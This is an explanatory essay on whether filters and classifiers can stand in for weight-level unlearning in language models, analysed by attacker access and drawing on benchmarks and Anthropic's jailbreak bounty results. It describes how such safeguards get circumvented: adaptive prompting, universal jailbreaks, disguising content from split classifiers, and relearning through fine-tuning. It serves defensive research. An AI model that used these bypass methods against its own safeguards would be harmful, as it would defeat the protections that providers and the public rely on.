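# Access Conditions Under Which Inference-Time Knowledge Suppression Is Enough

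## Suppressing knowledge, removing it, and who the attacker is

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of documents, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Some of that knowledge is unwelcome. A model may reproduce a private person's phone number or pages of a copyrighted novel, or explain techniques that would help someone build a weapon.

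A developer who discovers this after training can respond in two ways. Inference-time suppression uses prompts and filters to keep the knowledge out of the model's answers, without changing the weights. Weight-level unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer produces the knowledge or, better, no longer contains it. (Pretraining data filtering, which leaves the material out of the training data, only helps developers who have yet to train.) Suppression is quick to install and easy to reverse. Whether it is enough depends mainly on access, because the provider's filters all apply to someone who types questions into a website, but not to someone running a copy of the weights on their own machine.

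### The path of a query

Suppose a chatbot's model has memorised a private person's phone number, and a user asks for it. The provider's software first adds a system prompt before the question. This is text written by the provider, and it might instruct the model to refuse requests for contact details. An input filter then checks the question against a list of forbidden words, or uses a second model to recognise certain kinds of request. If it finds a match, it blocks or rewrites the question before the main model receives it.

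If the question gets through, the software cuts it into tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model uses its weights to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The software converts these scores into probabilities, uses them to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces the phone number a few digits at a time because its weights give the right digits high scores. Weight-level unlearning changes the weights that produce these scores. A provider can also adjust the scores without changing the weights. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes techniques that subtract scores computed with an assistant model, which the developer trains to isolate the influence of the unwanted data.

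The output filter comes last and checks the answer before the user sees it. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried some filters that simply searched for a person's name and others that used a second model to check whether the text contained information about anyone on a list.

In a closed API, the provider keeps the weights and only returns answers to queries, so it controls all of these points and the user controls only the question. A user who has a copy of the weights runs the model and decides whether to add a system prompt or filters. The only safeguard in the copy itself is whatever training left in the weights. A fine-tuning API divides control, because customers change the weights by training the model further on their own data while the provider still runs the filters.

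ChatGPT users accidentally discovered a filter at the end of 2024. 404 Media found that a prompt containing the name David Mayer, Jonathan Zittrain or Jonathan Turley produced an error, even in the middle of a conversation. Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected only the consumer apps and that OpenAI's API for programmers worked normally. Many of the blocked names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom it had produced lurid falsehoods. ZME Science reported that Guido Scorza, whose name was also blocked, had filed an erasure request under European law, but called that explanation far from confirmed. OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer, while other names still triggered the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. This evidence is more consistent with a list of names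 in the app's software than with a change to the weights, which would also have affected the API if it served the same model.

### Removal and suppression

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. It originally meant taking the influence of particular data out of a trained model without training a new one. Researchers were looking for ways to do this because people were gaining legal rights to have their data erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the term has since widened to cover two different goals: removal, which eliminates the effect of chosen training data on the model's weights, and suppression, which keeps chosen content out of the model's outputs.

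The sure way to remove knowledge in this sense is to delete the documents from the training set and retrain from scratch, which is often too expensive for a large model. Cheaper procedures retrain only part of a model, but the developer usually has to plan for them before the original training run, and most developers of language models did not.

Suppression in this sense includes filters, system prompts, and extra training that makes certain answers less likely, because such training also targets outputs and guarantees nothing about what the parameters still hold. Inference-time suppression is the part that leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can therefore run an unlearning algorithm, change many weights, and still achieve only suppression. That seems to be the usual result. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, found no method that reached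 true forgetting, by which they mean equivalence to a model retrained without the data.

Bogen and colleagues list several mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods deliver. One is that suppressing outputs is no substitute for removing training data. Suppose the provider of the chatbot above installs an output filter that searches for the phone number. The number is still in the weights, and the filter will miss it if the model spells the digits out as words. The filter also has to contain the number, or some description of it, to recognise it. So suppression can force a company to keep a record of information that someone asked it to delete. Whether this matters legally depends on what the law requires. If a statute requires removing the training data itself, Bogen and colleagues think that methods which do not guarantee removal would probably fall short.

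Conversely, removing training data does not guarantee that similar outputs stop. A model retrained without a particular phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like, and it may produce that number anyway. Similarly, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images under Creative Commons licences. This excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but not people's own photographs in which he appears, such as those taken at Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produces an image that a court could judge substantially similar to the character.

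The developers could also have removed every photograph with the character in the background, and then other cartoon mice, but at some point they would be destroying many harmless capabilities just to prevent one kind of output. Bogen and colleagues argue that there is no principled place to draw this line when the target is a concept rather than a list of documents. This is one reason they put "gold standard", the field's usual name for retraining from scratch, in quotation marks.

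A developer who fears what someone might do with the weights should aim to make the knowledge unrecoverable from them, whichever documents it came from, rather than focus on the history of the training data. Weight-level unlearning is meant to achieve this, but it can fail.

### Two goals in mathematical form

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, write the two goals down separately. Let $D$ be the full training data and $D_F$ the forget set, the data whose effect should go. What remains is the retain set, $D_R = D \setminus D_F$. Training on $D$ gave the model its present weights $\theta_D$, and training on $D_R$ alone would have given $\theta_{D_R}$. The first goal, approximate retraining, is to find weights $\theta$ such that

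$$\theta \approx \theta_{D_R}.$$

The symbol $\approx$ hides a difficulty. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. A precise definition has to compare probability distributions. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, require that for every set $S$ of possible results

$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Y \in S] + \delta,$$

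and the same with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged, where $X$ is the result of unlearning and $Y$ the result of retraining. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ close to zero, no test can reliably tell the two apart. Neel and colleagues prove that certain algorithms meet this condition, but only for convex models, a mathematically well-behaved class to which language models do not belong. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their own method.

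Neel and colleagues also distinguish two standards for deletion, which matters directly for filters. The stronger standard requires everything the system stores to look as it would after retraining, while the weaker requires this only of what the system publishes. Under the weaker standard, the operator may keep a secret state that still reflects the deleted data, and outsiders have to trust that it stays secret. For the stronger standard, *Unlearning at Scale*, a 2025 paper on exact deletion, notes that a developer who means to continue training must also match the optimiser's state (the running averages that steer each training step), because the same weights with different averages will develop differently. The goal is to remove the data's influence, and the paper adds that even a perfect match of weights cannot prove that nobody ever trained on the data.

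The second goal, output suppression, suits cases where nobody knows which documents gave the model an ability. Here the forget set is a sample of unwanted outputs, and the retain set is a sample of the uses that should stay as they are, which need not be the rest of the training data. The developer looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_F(\theta) \;-\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_R}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_{\theta_D}(\cdot \mid x),\ \rho_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

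The term $\mathcal{L}_F$ rises as the forget-set outputs become less probable. The other term is a penalty, without which a model that produced gibberish for every prompt would score very well. For a prompt $x$ from the retain set, $\rho_{\theta_D}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the original model's distribution over next tokens and $\rho_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the changed model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is zero when they agree exactly and grows as they separate. The number $\gamma$ sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to keep ordinary behaviour stable.

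This literature often uses two benchmarks, each of which fits one of the goals more closely. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each. Researchers train a model on all of them, make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors, and compare it with a model that never saw those authors. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for hazardous knowledge. An unlearned model should do badly on these questions while keeping its general abilities.

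A filter cannot meet the retraining goal because it leaves $\theta$ equal to $\theta_D$, no closer to $\theta_{D_R}$ than before. Read literally, it cannot meet the suppression goal either, since that formula also searches over weights. But the formula is meant to make unwanted answers rare and keep other answers the same, and one can measure both on the text the user receives, whatever produced it. By that measure, an ideal filter would be perfect because it would stop every forget-set answer and alter nothing else. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as bringing the output distribution as close as possible to a retrained model's, and they expressly allow methods that change only the prompt.

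Thaker and colleagues concede that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model, at least without further engineering. They reply that API users never have the retrained model to compare with, so the test may reject a safeguard that works well against any realistic user. This is a good argument as long as users are confined to the API, but it does not defend the filter against someone who has the weights. The choice between suppressing knowledge and removing it therefore depends on what access the attacker is assumed to have.

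### What a threat model has to state

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what counts as their success. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, observe that most unlearning papers never state one. This makes results hard to compare, because "the model no longer reveals the fact" may mean that it withstood one ordinary question or a month of determined effort. For their own experiments, they assumed the weakest attacker they considered reasonable, one who asks ordinary questions on the benchmark's topic and in its language, without automated search or access to the model's internals.

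Access to the weights is the first thing to settle, for the reasons above, and it comes in degrees. An attacker may have a full copy, or may only be able to change the weights through a provider's fine-tuning service without seeing them.

The statement should also specify whether the attacker sees output scores or only finished text. A model can decline to give an answer and still rank the right answer above wrong ones. To detect this, Maini and colleagues included the truth ratio in TOFU, which divides the average probability the model assigns to several false answers by the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the true one. A low ratio means the model still gives the true answer a higher probability, even if it never outputs it. An attacker who can read the scores can make the same comparison, and an output filter that checks only text won't block it.

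The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. A safeguard that fails once in ten thousand attempts is nearly perfect against a casual user but close to useless against an automated script that can query the model all night, unless the provider limits queries or notices the pattern. Shankar and colleagues make the related point that suppressing behaviour is sufficient against casual extraction but not against someone who searches systematically for prompts that get through.

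If a company published a model's weights before unlearning, the old copy still contains the data, and Thaker and colleagues note in their study of filters that unlearning may then be moot for privacy. Earlier versions can also reveal private information when an attacker sees only the model's answers. Neel and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker who observes a model before and after a deletion can use the difference to infer whose data was removed, even if the deletion looks flawless in the new model.

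The attacker's effort includes money, computing power, skill and patience. It matters most where a safeguard makes the knowledge harder to recover but not impossible, since difficulty that deters a casual attacker may not deter a state. A description of the attacker also has to include what counts as success. Someone looking for a person's phone number needs only one correct answer, while someone trying to build a weapon needs many that fit together. Li and colleagues therefore warn that a high score on WMDP does not by itself make a model dangerous.

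Security researchers often sort attackers into three categories by their access. A black-box attacker can only send queries, a gray-box attacker also knows something about the model's structure or the unlearning procedure, and a white-box attacker has full access. Shankar and colleagues use this scheme, which is convenient, but the gray-box category is too broad to be very useful. They include relearning in it, which is the return of supposedly unlearned knowledge after a small amount of further training. Knowing a model's architecture isn't enough to train it, however. An attacker also needs the weights or a fine-tuning service, and filters perform very differently in those two cases.

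### A sum over access routes

Most providers face more than one kind of attacker at a time. The same model may answer the public through an API, run without filters on the provider's internal systems, and sit on servers that a thief could break into. To compare safeguards across all of these, one can add up the expected harm:

$$\text{risk}(s) = \sum_{r} P(r \text{ opens}) \times P(s \text{ fails} \mid r \text{ opens}) \times H_r.$$

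Here $s$ is a safeguard or combination of safeguards, and $r$ indexes the access routes. This is ordinary expected-loss arithmetic and does not come from the unlearning papers above.

The first factor is the chance that an attacker obtains a particular kind of access within a stated period. Access through a public API is practically certain because the provider offers it deliberately. The chance of weight theft depends on the provider's security and on who the attacker is. The period has to be the same for every route. It should also cover the time in which the knowledge stays harmful, since a provider can shut down a service but cannot recall stolen weights.

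The second factor is the conditional probability that the safeguard fails against attackers who use that route, given the scores, queries, old versions and effort that the threat model assumes they have. A single failure rate averaged over all circumstances would be of little use, since the same filter can be strong on one route and absent on another. Benchmark results belong in this factor, but only for routes that resemble the test conditions.

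The last factor, $H_r$, is the harm that follows from a failure, and it should count only what the model adds. Li and colleagues remark that a low-skilled actor could easily find some of the synthetic biology in WMDP online. A model that repeats this material adds little harm. The harm can differ between routes even when the knowledge is the same. Someone who steals the model can run it unobserved for years, while a provider that notices misuse of its API can close the account.

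None of the three factors is easy to estimate, and for rare events such as theft, the estimate may span a factor of ten or more. The routes also overlap, since a person who steals the weights may have used the API first. Each harm should therefore be assigned only to the route through which it occurred, to avoid counting it twice.

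## Closed APIs, where users can only send queries

A user of a closed API sees only the model's answers. Suppose a provider runs two versions of the chatbot that memorised a private phone number, one behind a filter and one with changed weights. Suppose also that any given answer is equally likely from either version, whatever the prompt and the conversation so far. Then any complete conversation is also equally likely with either version, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This holds even if the user chooses each question based on earlier answers. Any guess at the number based on the conversation will therefore be equally accurate against either version.

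The argument still works if the two versions' answers differ slightly. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference, at any single step, between the probabilities that the two versions give to the same set of answers. After $n$ queries, the probabilities they give to any set of whole conversations differ by at most $n\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.001, then after a hundred queries the user's chance of learning the number differs between the two versions by at most 10 percentage points.

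Behind an API, changing a model's weights cannot protect a secret better than a filter that produces the same outputs. Real filters and unlearning methods have to be compared by testing how close each gets to the desired outputs on the prompts people send, and how much each damages other answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, adopt this standard under the name "weak unlearning". They require a model to behave like one retrained without the unwanted data, but place no requirement on its weights because their users cannot access them. They note that a filter with a stock refusal fails this standard, since a model that never saw the data would be unlikely to reply with a template. The difference matters when a refusal reveals that something is being hidden, as ChatGPT's blocked names did in 2024. But a refusal is no more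 useful than an ignorant answer to someone who wants instructions for a weapon.

### Prompts and filters on the unlearning benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues made the original experimental case for filters, and they assumed a weak adversary. Their "honest but curious" user asks ordinary questions about the withdrawn information but doesn't design prompts to defeat the safeguard or adapt questions to earlier answers. The user also has access only to the current model.

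Thaker and colleagues first used a benchmark by Eldan and Russinovich, who had fine-tuned the small open model Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. It has 300 questions about the books, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with them. Instead of changing the weights, Thaker and colleagues put a short instruction before every question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the series and not to mention that it had unlearned anything. This halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. With the same instruction, the 13-billion-parameter version did better than the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 did better than all the Llama models, including the fine-tuned ones. These results suggest that prompting works better as models get better at following instructions, but they don't establish that prompting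 beats fine-tuning on any one model, because the comparisons mix models of different sizes.

The instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to Harry Potter, from 0.577 to 0.189, which is worse than guessing among the four options. Fine-tuning had only reduced it to 0.557. Scores on two other tests barely changed, and the score on a third fell from 0.744 to 0.639. The provider would send this instruction with every question, so the side effects would reach every user.

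On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the same kind of instruction did not change the model's responses. The researchers therefore tried four output filters: GPT-4, asked whether the text contained information about anyone on the list; Llama-2-7B, asked the same question; Llama-2-7B with a small classification layer trained on TOFU data; and a plain search for the authors' names. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of forget-set questions on which the system withheld an answer, and the second is the percentage of other questions that it answered correctly.

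| Output filter | 2 authors to forget | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Name search | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

The untrained small model's first figure on ten authors looks excellent only because the model blocked nearly everything, including about nine in ten legitimate answers. A cheap training run on a single graphics card fixed most of this. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the TOFU data. A hospital with a model trained on patient records could not send the model's answers to another company's filter without creating a new privacy problem.

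The name search works on TOFU because nearly every question contains the name of exactly one author, which makes forbidden questions trivial to recognise. Its success therefore reflects the benchmark's design more than the strength of filters. Thaker and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend using simple filters to check whether a benchmark is too easy.

WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, was harder because its answers are single letters, which give an output filter nothing to examine. The researchers filtered the questions instead, using Llama-2-7B with no extra training to judge whether each would suit an ordinary college exam. If not, the system told the main model to give a random wrong answer. This reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 47.5%. RMU, the weight-level unlearning method that came with the benchmark, reduced it much further, to 31.2%,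 where guessing would give 25%. But RMU also did more damage in neighbouring subjects, cutting accuracy on a harmless virology exam from 52.4% to 25.9%, while the filter left it at 48.2%.

### Better detectors

These were deliberately simple baselines, and later filters do much better. Liu and colleagues train a classifier to recognise questions on the forbidden topic. When it finds one, the system adds noise to the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model. The model then answers a distorted version of the question, so the user gets an ordinary wrong answer instead of a refusal. The developer tunes the strength of the noise, a single number, until the outputs resemble those expected from a retrained model.

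With this method, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored between 24.4% and 26.5% on WMDP's three subjects, which is about chance, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU stayed at 58.9%. The same noise setting worked on models of up to 236 billion parameters. In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of law while keeping jurisprudence. RMU cut the model's jurisprudence score from 74.1% to 37.0%, while the filter left it unchanged. TOFU is an easy test for the classifier, which trains on the entire forget set. The WMDP result is better evidence because the classifier was trained on synthetic questions and applied to the real ones only in the final test.

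More recent systems require less of the model they protect. *CBD* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works with an API that returns only finished text. It starts with two copies of a small language model and trains one on the forget set, while keeping it close to the other on everything else. Each new question goes to both copies. If they disagree strongly, the question probably concerns the forget set, and the untouched small copy answers it in place of the main model. On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, this caught 93% of forget-set questions and wrongly diverted 3% of the others. An earlier variant caught only 3% of forget-set questions, because the two kinds of question share so much wording that the training signal disappeared. On WMDP, the method lowered accuracy to 25.68%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 59.01% to 52.67%, so detection errors still reduce general performance when the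 forbidden subject has no sharp boundary.

Preparing the detector took about three minutes on one graphics card, so the provider can act on an erasure request the same day and decide later what to do about the weights.

*DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector with a second model that writes step-by-step instructions for how the main model should handle a flagged question. For private data, the detector stores numerical representations of paraphrased questions but not the original answers. This partly solves the problem that a filter has to keep a record of what it hides, but the detector also matches people's names, so it still needs the names of the people it protects.

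### The same question in another form

Changing the weights might remove the need to recognise forbidden questions, since the model would no longer contain the facts, however the user asked for them. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this with questions about 200 well-known people. As in the filter study, their user asked only plain questions and used no tricks, but could ask for the same fact in different forms. For example, the user might ask for Stephen King's year of birth with a direct question, a sentence with a gap, or a multiple-choice item.

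Rejection tuning, which trains the model to decline questions about the target, reduced the probability of the right answer on Llama3-8B by 58% for direct questions, 34% for gap-filling and under 6% for multiple choice. It had mostly taught the model to refuse a certain kind of sentence. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, reduced the probability by 42% for direct questions and 49% for gap-filling, but only 20% for multiple choice, where the right answer is a letter such as "A" that the training had never made less likely.

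Some apparent successes in Mistral-7B, the other model Ye and colleagues tested, were general damage. When the model had to spell out its answers character by character, one method cut the probability of the right answer by 80% on the forget set and 72% on the retain set. They also propose their own method, which edits the weights so that the model treats one person as another. It was the most effective method on Llama3-8B in all four forms, but reduced the multiple-choice probability by only a quarter.

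Filters also depend on format, as the single-letter answers in WMDP showed. But a filter that checks the question can detect Stephen King's name in any of these formats, and would be more likely to fail on a question that describes him without naming him. Unlearning and filtering therefore have different weaknesses, and these results don't show that unlearning is the stronger choice when users can only send queries. Behind an API, unlearning is most useful as a second layer, because it might work on questions where the filter fails.

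Fine-tuned and prompted models also respond differently when suppression works as intended. Thaker and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were more likely to invent an answer, while prompted models tended to decline. Liu and colleagues count a plausible wrong answer as a success because a model retrained without the data would also guess. But for someone who has already complained about false statements about them, a new false statement may be worse than a refusal.

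### Repeated attempts

So far the user has asked each question once. Suppose instead that the user keeps trying, that the filter misses a fraction $m$ of forbidden queries, and that each attempt is an independent draw. The probability of getting through at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-m)^n.$$

A filter that misses 5% of queries, as the GPT-4 filter did on TOFU's smallest set, fails at least once in 14 attempts with probability $1-0.95^{14}$, about 51%, and at least once in 45 attempts with probability 90%. If the provider reduces the miss rate to one in a thousand, a user needs 693 attempts for an even chance of getting a query past the filter.

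Real misses are correlated. A name search gives the same result for the same question every time, so asking it 14 times is no better than asking once. In the extreme case, where 5% of phrasings always get through and the rest never do, someone who picks a phrasing at random and sticks to it has a 5% chance of success however often they repeat it. The effect is smaller when miss rates vary less sharply between approaches. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail, $(1-m)^n$, is a convex function of the miss rate $m$, so its average over different miss rates is at least as large as its value at the average miss rate. The formula therefore overstates the chance of success for an attacker who picks an approach at random and never changes it.

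An attacker who changes approach and learns from each refusal can do better than the formula suggests. After the first success, dependence between misses also helps the attacker. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. If an attacker needed eight answers, each with an independent 5% chance, the probability of getting all eight on the first try would be about 4 in 100 billion. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker searches only once and can then get the other seven answers with little extra effort.

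Adding a second filter helps less when it misses the same queries as the first. Two filters that each miss 5% of queries would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they missed the same ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the scores that different detectors gave to attempted jailbreaks. Scores from two language models of different sizes agreed more closely than scores from the larger model and a simpler detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. The larger model also blocked more attacks when paired with the simpler detector than with the other language model.

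A provider can also change the number of attempts. A rate limit caps $n$ directly. Account bans are more powerful because most failed attempts are visible to the provider. Suppose each blocked query leads to a ban with probability $b$. The attacker then succeeds before being banned with probability

$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)\,b}.$$

With $m$ at 5% and $b$ at 10%, an attacker with one account has about a 34% chance of success, however many queries they send. If the provider banned every account at its first blocked query, the chance would be 5%. Opening more accounts weakens the effect of bans. In the 10% case, an attacker with five accounts would have about an 88% chance of success. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the cost of opening another account can matter as much as the filter's miss rate. Monitoring also helps after a jailbreak succeeds, because a provider that finds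 the conversation in its logs can retrain the filter, and the jailbreak may stop working before the attacker has collected everything they need.

### Classifiers in deployment

The fullest published evidence on filters against determined users comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then use a language model to generate many examples of each and train classifiers on them. In the version Sharma and colleagues describe, one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier stops the answer as soon as its estimate of harm crosses a threshold.

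Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They invited 405 people to try to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 183 active participants. By a conservative estimate, participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives, though some participants extracted some harmful information. The researchers traced one apparent complete success to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered.

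The prototype refused too many harmless requests for general use, so the researchers trained a second system focused on chemical weapons. They tested it mainly with automated attacks that it had not seen in training. It refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also increased refusals of real users' traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to answer by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the prototype, so those results and the small increase in refusals do not describe the same system.

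During a public challenge in February 2025, Jan Leike of Anthropic reported in a post that someone had passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of collective effort, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (quoted in The Decoder, 2025). According to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, the company behind the bounty programme, four teams eventually won prizes, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one.

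Cunningham and colleagues then rebuilt the system because attackers had found ways to disguise material from its two classifiers, each of which saw only one side of the conversation. The new classifier reads the answer together with the question. To save money, the final version first applies a linear probe, a very simple classifier whose inputs are numbers the protected model already computes. The system runs a separate language model only when the probe flags an exchange, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic. None of this changes the protected model's weights.

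The researchers paid people to try to make each version answer eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
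| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is easy to believe, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% Poisson confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which includes the estimates for all three other systems. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. The evidence supports the claim that the cheaper system is roughly as secure as the expensive ones, which is important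 for a provider deciding whether it can afford the protection.

Unlike the miss rate $m$, these rates measure how often attackers discovered a method that worked on most of the questions. Anyone who learned such a method could reuse it, so the time needed to find one is a more natural measure. The one vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find. For the two-stage system, no bounty participants found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The strength of the evidence from a given number of testing hours therefore depends on who did the testing.

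An attack may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that had worked against the older design to a set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Answers this unreliable are much less useful to a novice who cannot tell right instructions from wrong ones. The researchers are not very reassured, because one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, which suggests that attacks with even smaller losses may exist.

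Anthropic's researchers produced all of these figures. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked several versions of the system. Cunningham and colleagues thank them but don't report their results separately, so the paper has no independent block rate to compare with Anthropic's.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, ordinary users have one query in 2,000 refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of false alarms is lower. If refusals were random, a person who sent a thousand harmless queries in a year would have up to a 39% chance of at least one refusal. But refusals are not random, and the chance is probably higher for biologists and chemists, because the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. A provider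 therefore can't ban every user at the first blocked query, and the ban probability $b$ has to depend on the pattern of an account's behaviour.

How far this evidence supports suppression depends on what the attacker wants. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they think a non-expert would need detailed, reliable help with many steps to produce a weapon. A system that occasionally leaks a fragment can still prevent that, but it would not adequately protect the memorised phone number. For a single known fact, though, the provider can write a much narrower filter, and the comparison with unlearning would have to test that narrower task.

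### What an API gives away besides finished answers

The argument from identical outputs applies to everything the user receives, and many APIs return more than a finished answer. Liu and colleagues assume that users may also see the scores for the tokens in the output. These scores help an attacker search for a prompt that draws out the forbidden answer, because they show whether a change to the prompt made that answer more likely, even when it did not appear. A provider can withhold the scores. It can also put its safeguard before the main model, as Xie and colleagues do. The scores for a diverted question would then come from a small model that was never trained on the forget set, although that model may have learned related information from other data.

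Streaming creates another leak. Users like to see an answer as the model writes it, but the provider cannot take back text it has already shown. If a classifier needs half a page to detect a problem, the user has already seen that much. This may be tolerable for a long set of instructions, since the attacker needs the rest. But a phone number takes only a few tokens, so the provider would need to hold the text back until the classifier had checked it.

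Providers often keep older models available so that customers' products don't suddenly change. A user who can query a version from before the removal has no need to attack the new one, and can also compare the two to infer whose data was removed. Suppression has a practical advantage here because the provider can put one filter in front of every version, whereas it would have to unlearn the data from each model separately or retire the old ones. But the filter must cover every way users can query the models, which ChatGPT's name filter did not.

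### When a customer builds on the API

Many people use a model only through another company's product, which sends their questions to the provider's API and returns the answers. That company usually writes the system prompt and can add its own filters. The provider's classifiers run on the provider's servers and apply to every customer, unless the provider turns them off for selected ones.

A company in this position can't change the model's weights, but it can suppress information in its own product without the provider's help. Methods such as that of Xie and colleagues are designed for this case. Xie and colleagues state that their method reduces exposure at the service interface and assumes that all access to the model passes through the filter. Anyone who opens an account with the provider and asks the same question there will bypass the company's filter. If a person wants their phone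 number kept from the public, a filter in one company's app hides it only from that app's users, and the provider has to apply its own filter to hide it from everyone else.

The provider also has to decide which instructions a customer may override. Besides its weak results on TOFU, a safeguard that exists only in the system prompt is a poor choice when customers write that prompt themselves. A classifier outside the model avoids this problem because neither customers nor users can edit it through the API.

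Even if a filter blocks everything it should, people can collect the answers it permits and use them to train another model that the provider doesn't control.

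## Fine-tuning APIs, where customers change the model but the provider runs it

Some providers also let customers train the provider's own model. A law firm might upload a few hundred letters in its house style and receive the name of a private version of the model that writes the same way. The new version stays on the provider's servers.

Fine-tuning APIs lie between closed APIs and weight access, because the provider can still filter every question and answer, but the customer can undo changes the provider made to the weights. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones.

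The attacker may be a customer who trains the model in order to recover what the provider suppressed. It may also be a user of the customer's product, if harmless training has accidentally weakened a safeguard. That user can only send queries, but the model answering them has changed since the provider tested it.

### From the uploaded file to the hosted model

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* asks the customer to upload a file of at least ten examples, each containing a prompt and the answer the model should give. The provider then has the full text of the training data and knows which account sent it, so it can search the file for material from the forget set, remove examples or refuse the job.

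The provider then screens the customer's training data. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has described an automatic check that rejects a file and lists the types of harm it found, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail this check. Screening can also stop harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that the service had rejected a file as unsafe, although GPT-3.5 had accepted the same data and OpenAI's public moderation model flagged none of it. This is one customer's account, but it suggests that the screen checks for something the public tool does not. Stanford HAI reports that researchers have also defeated the screening of customer data.

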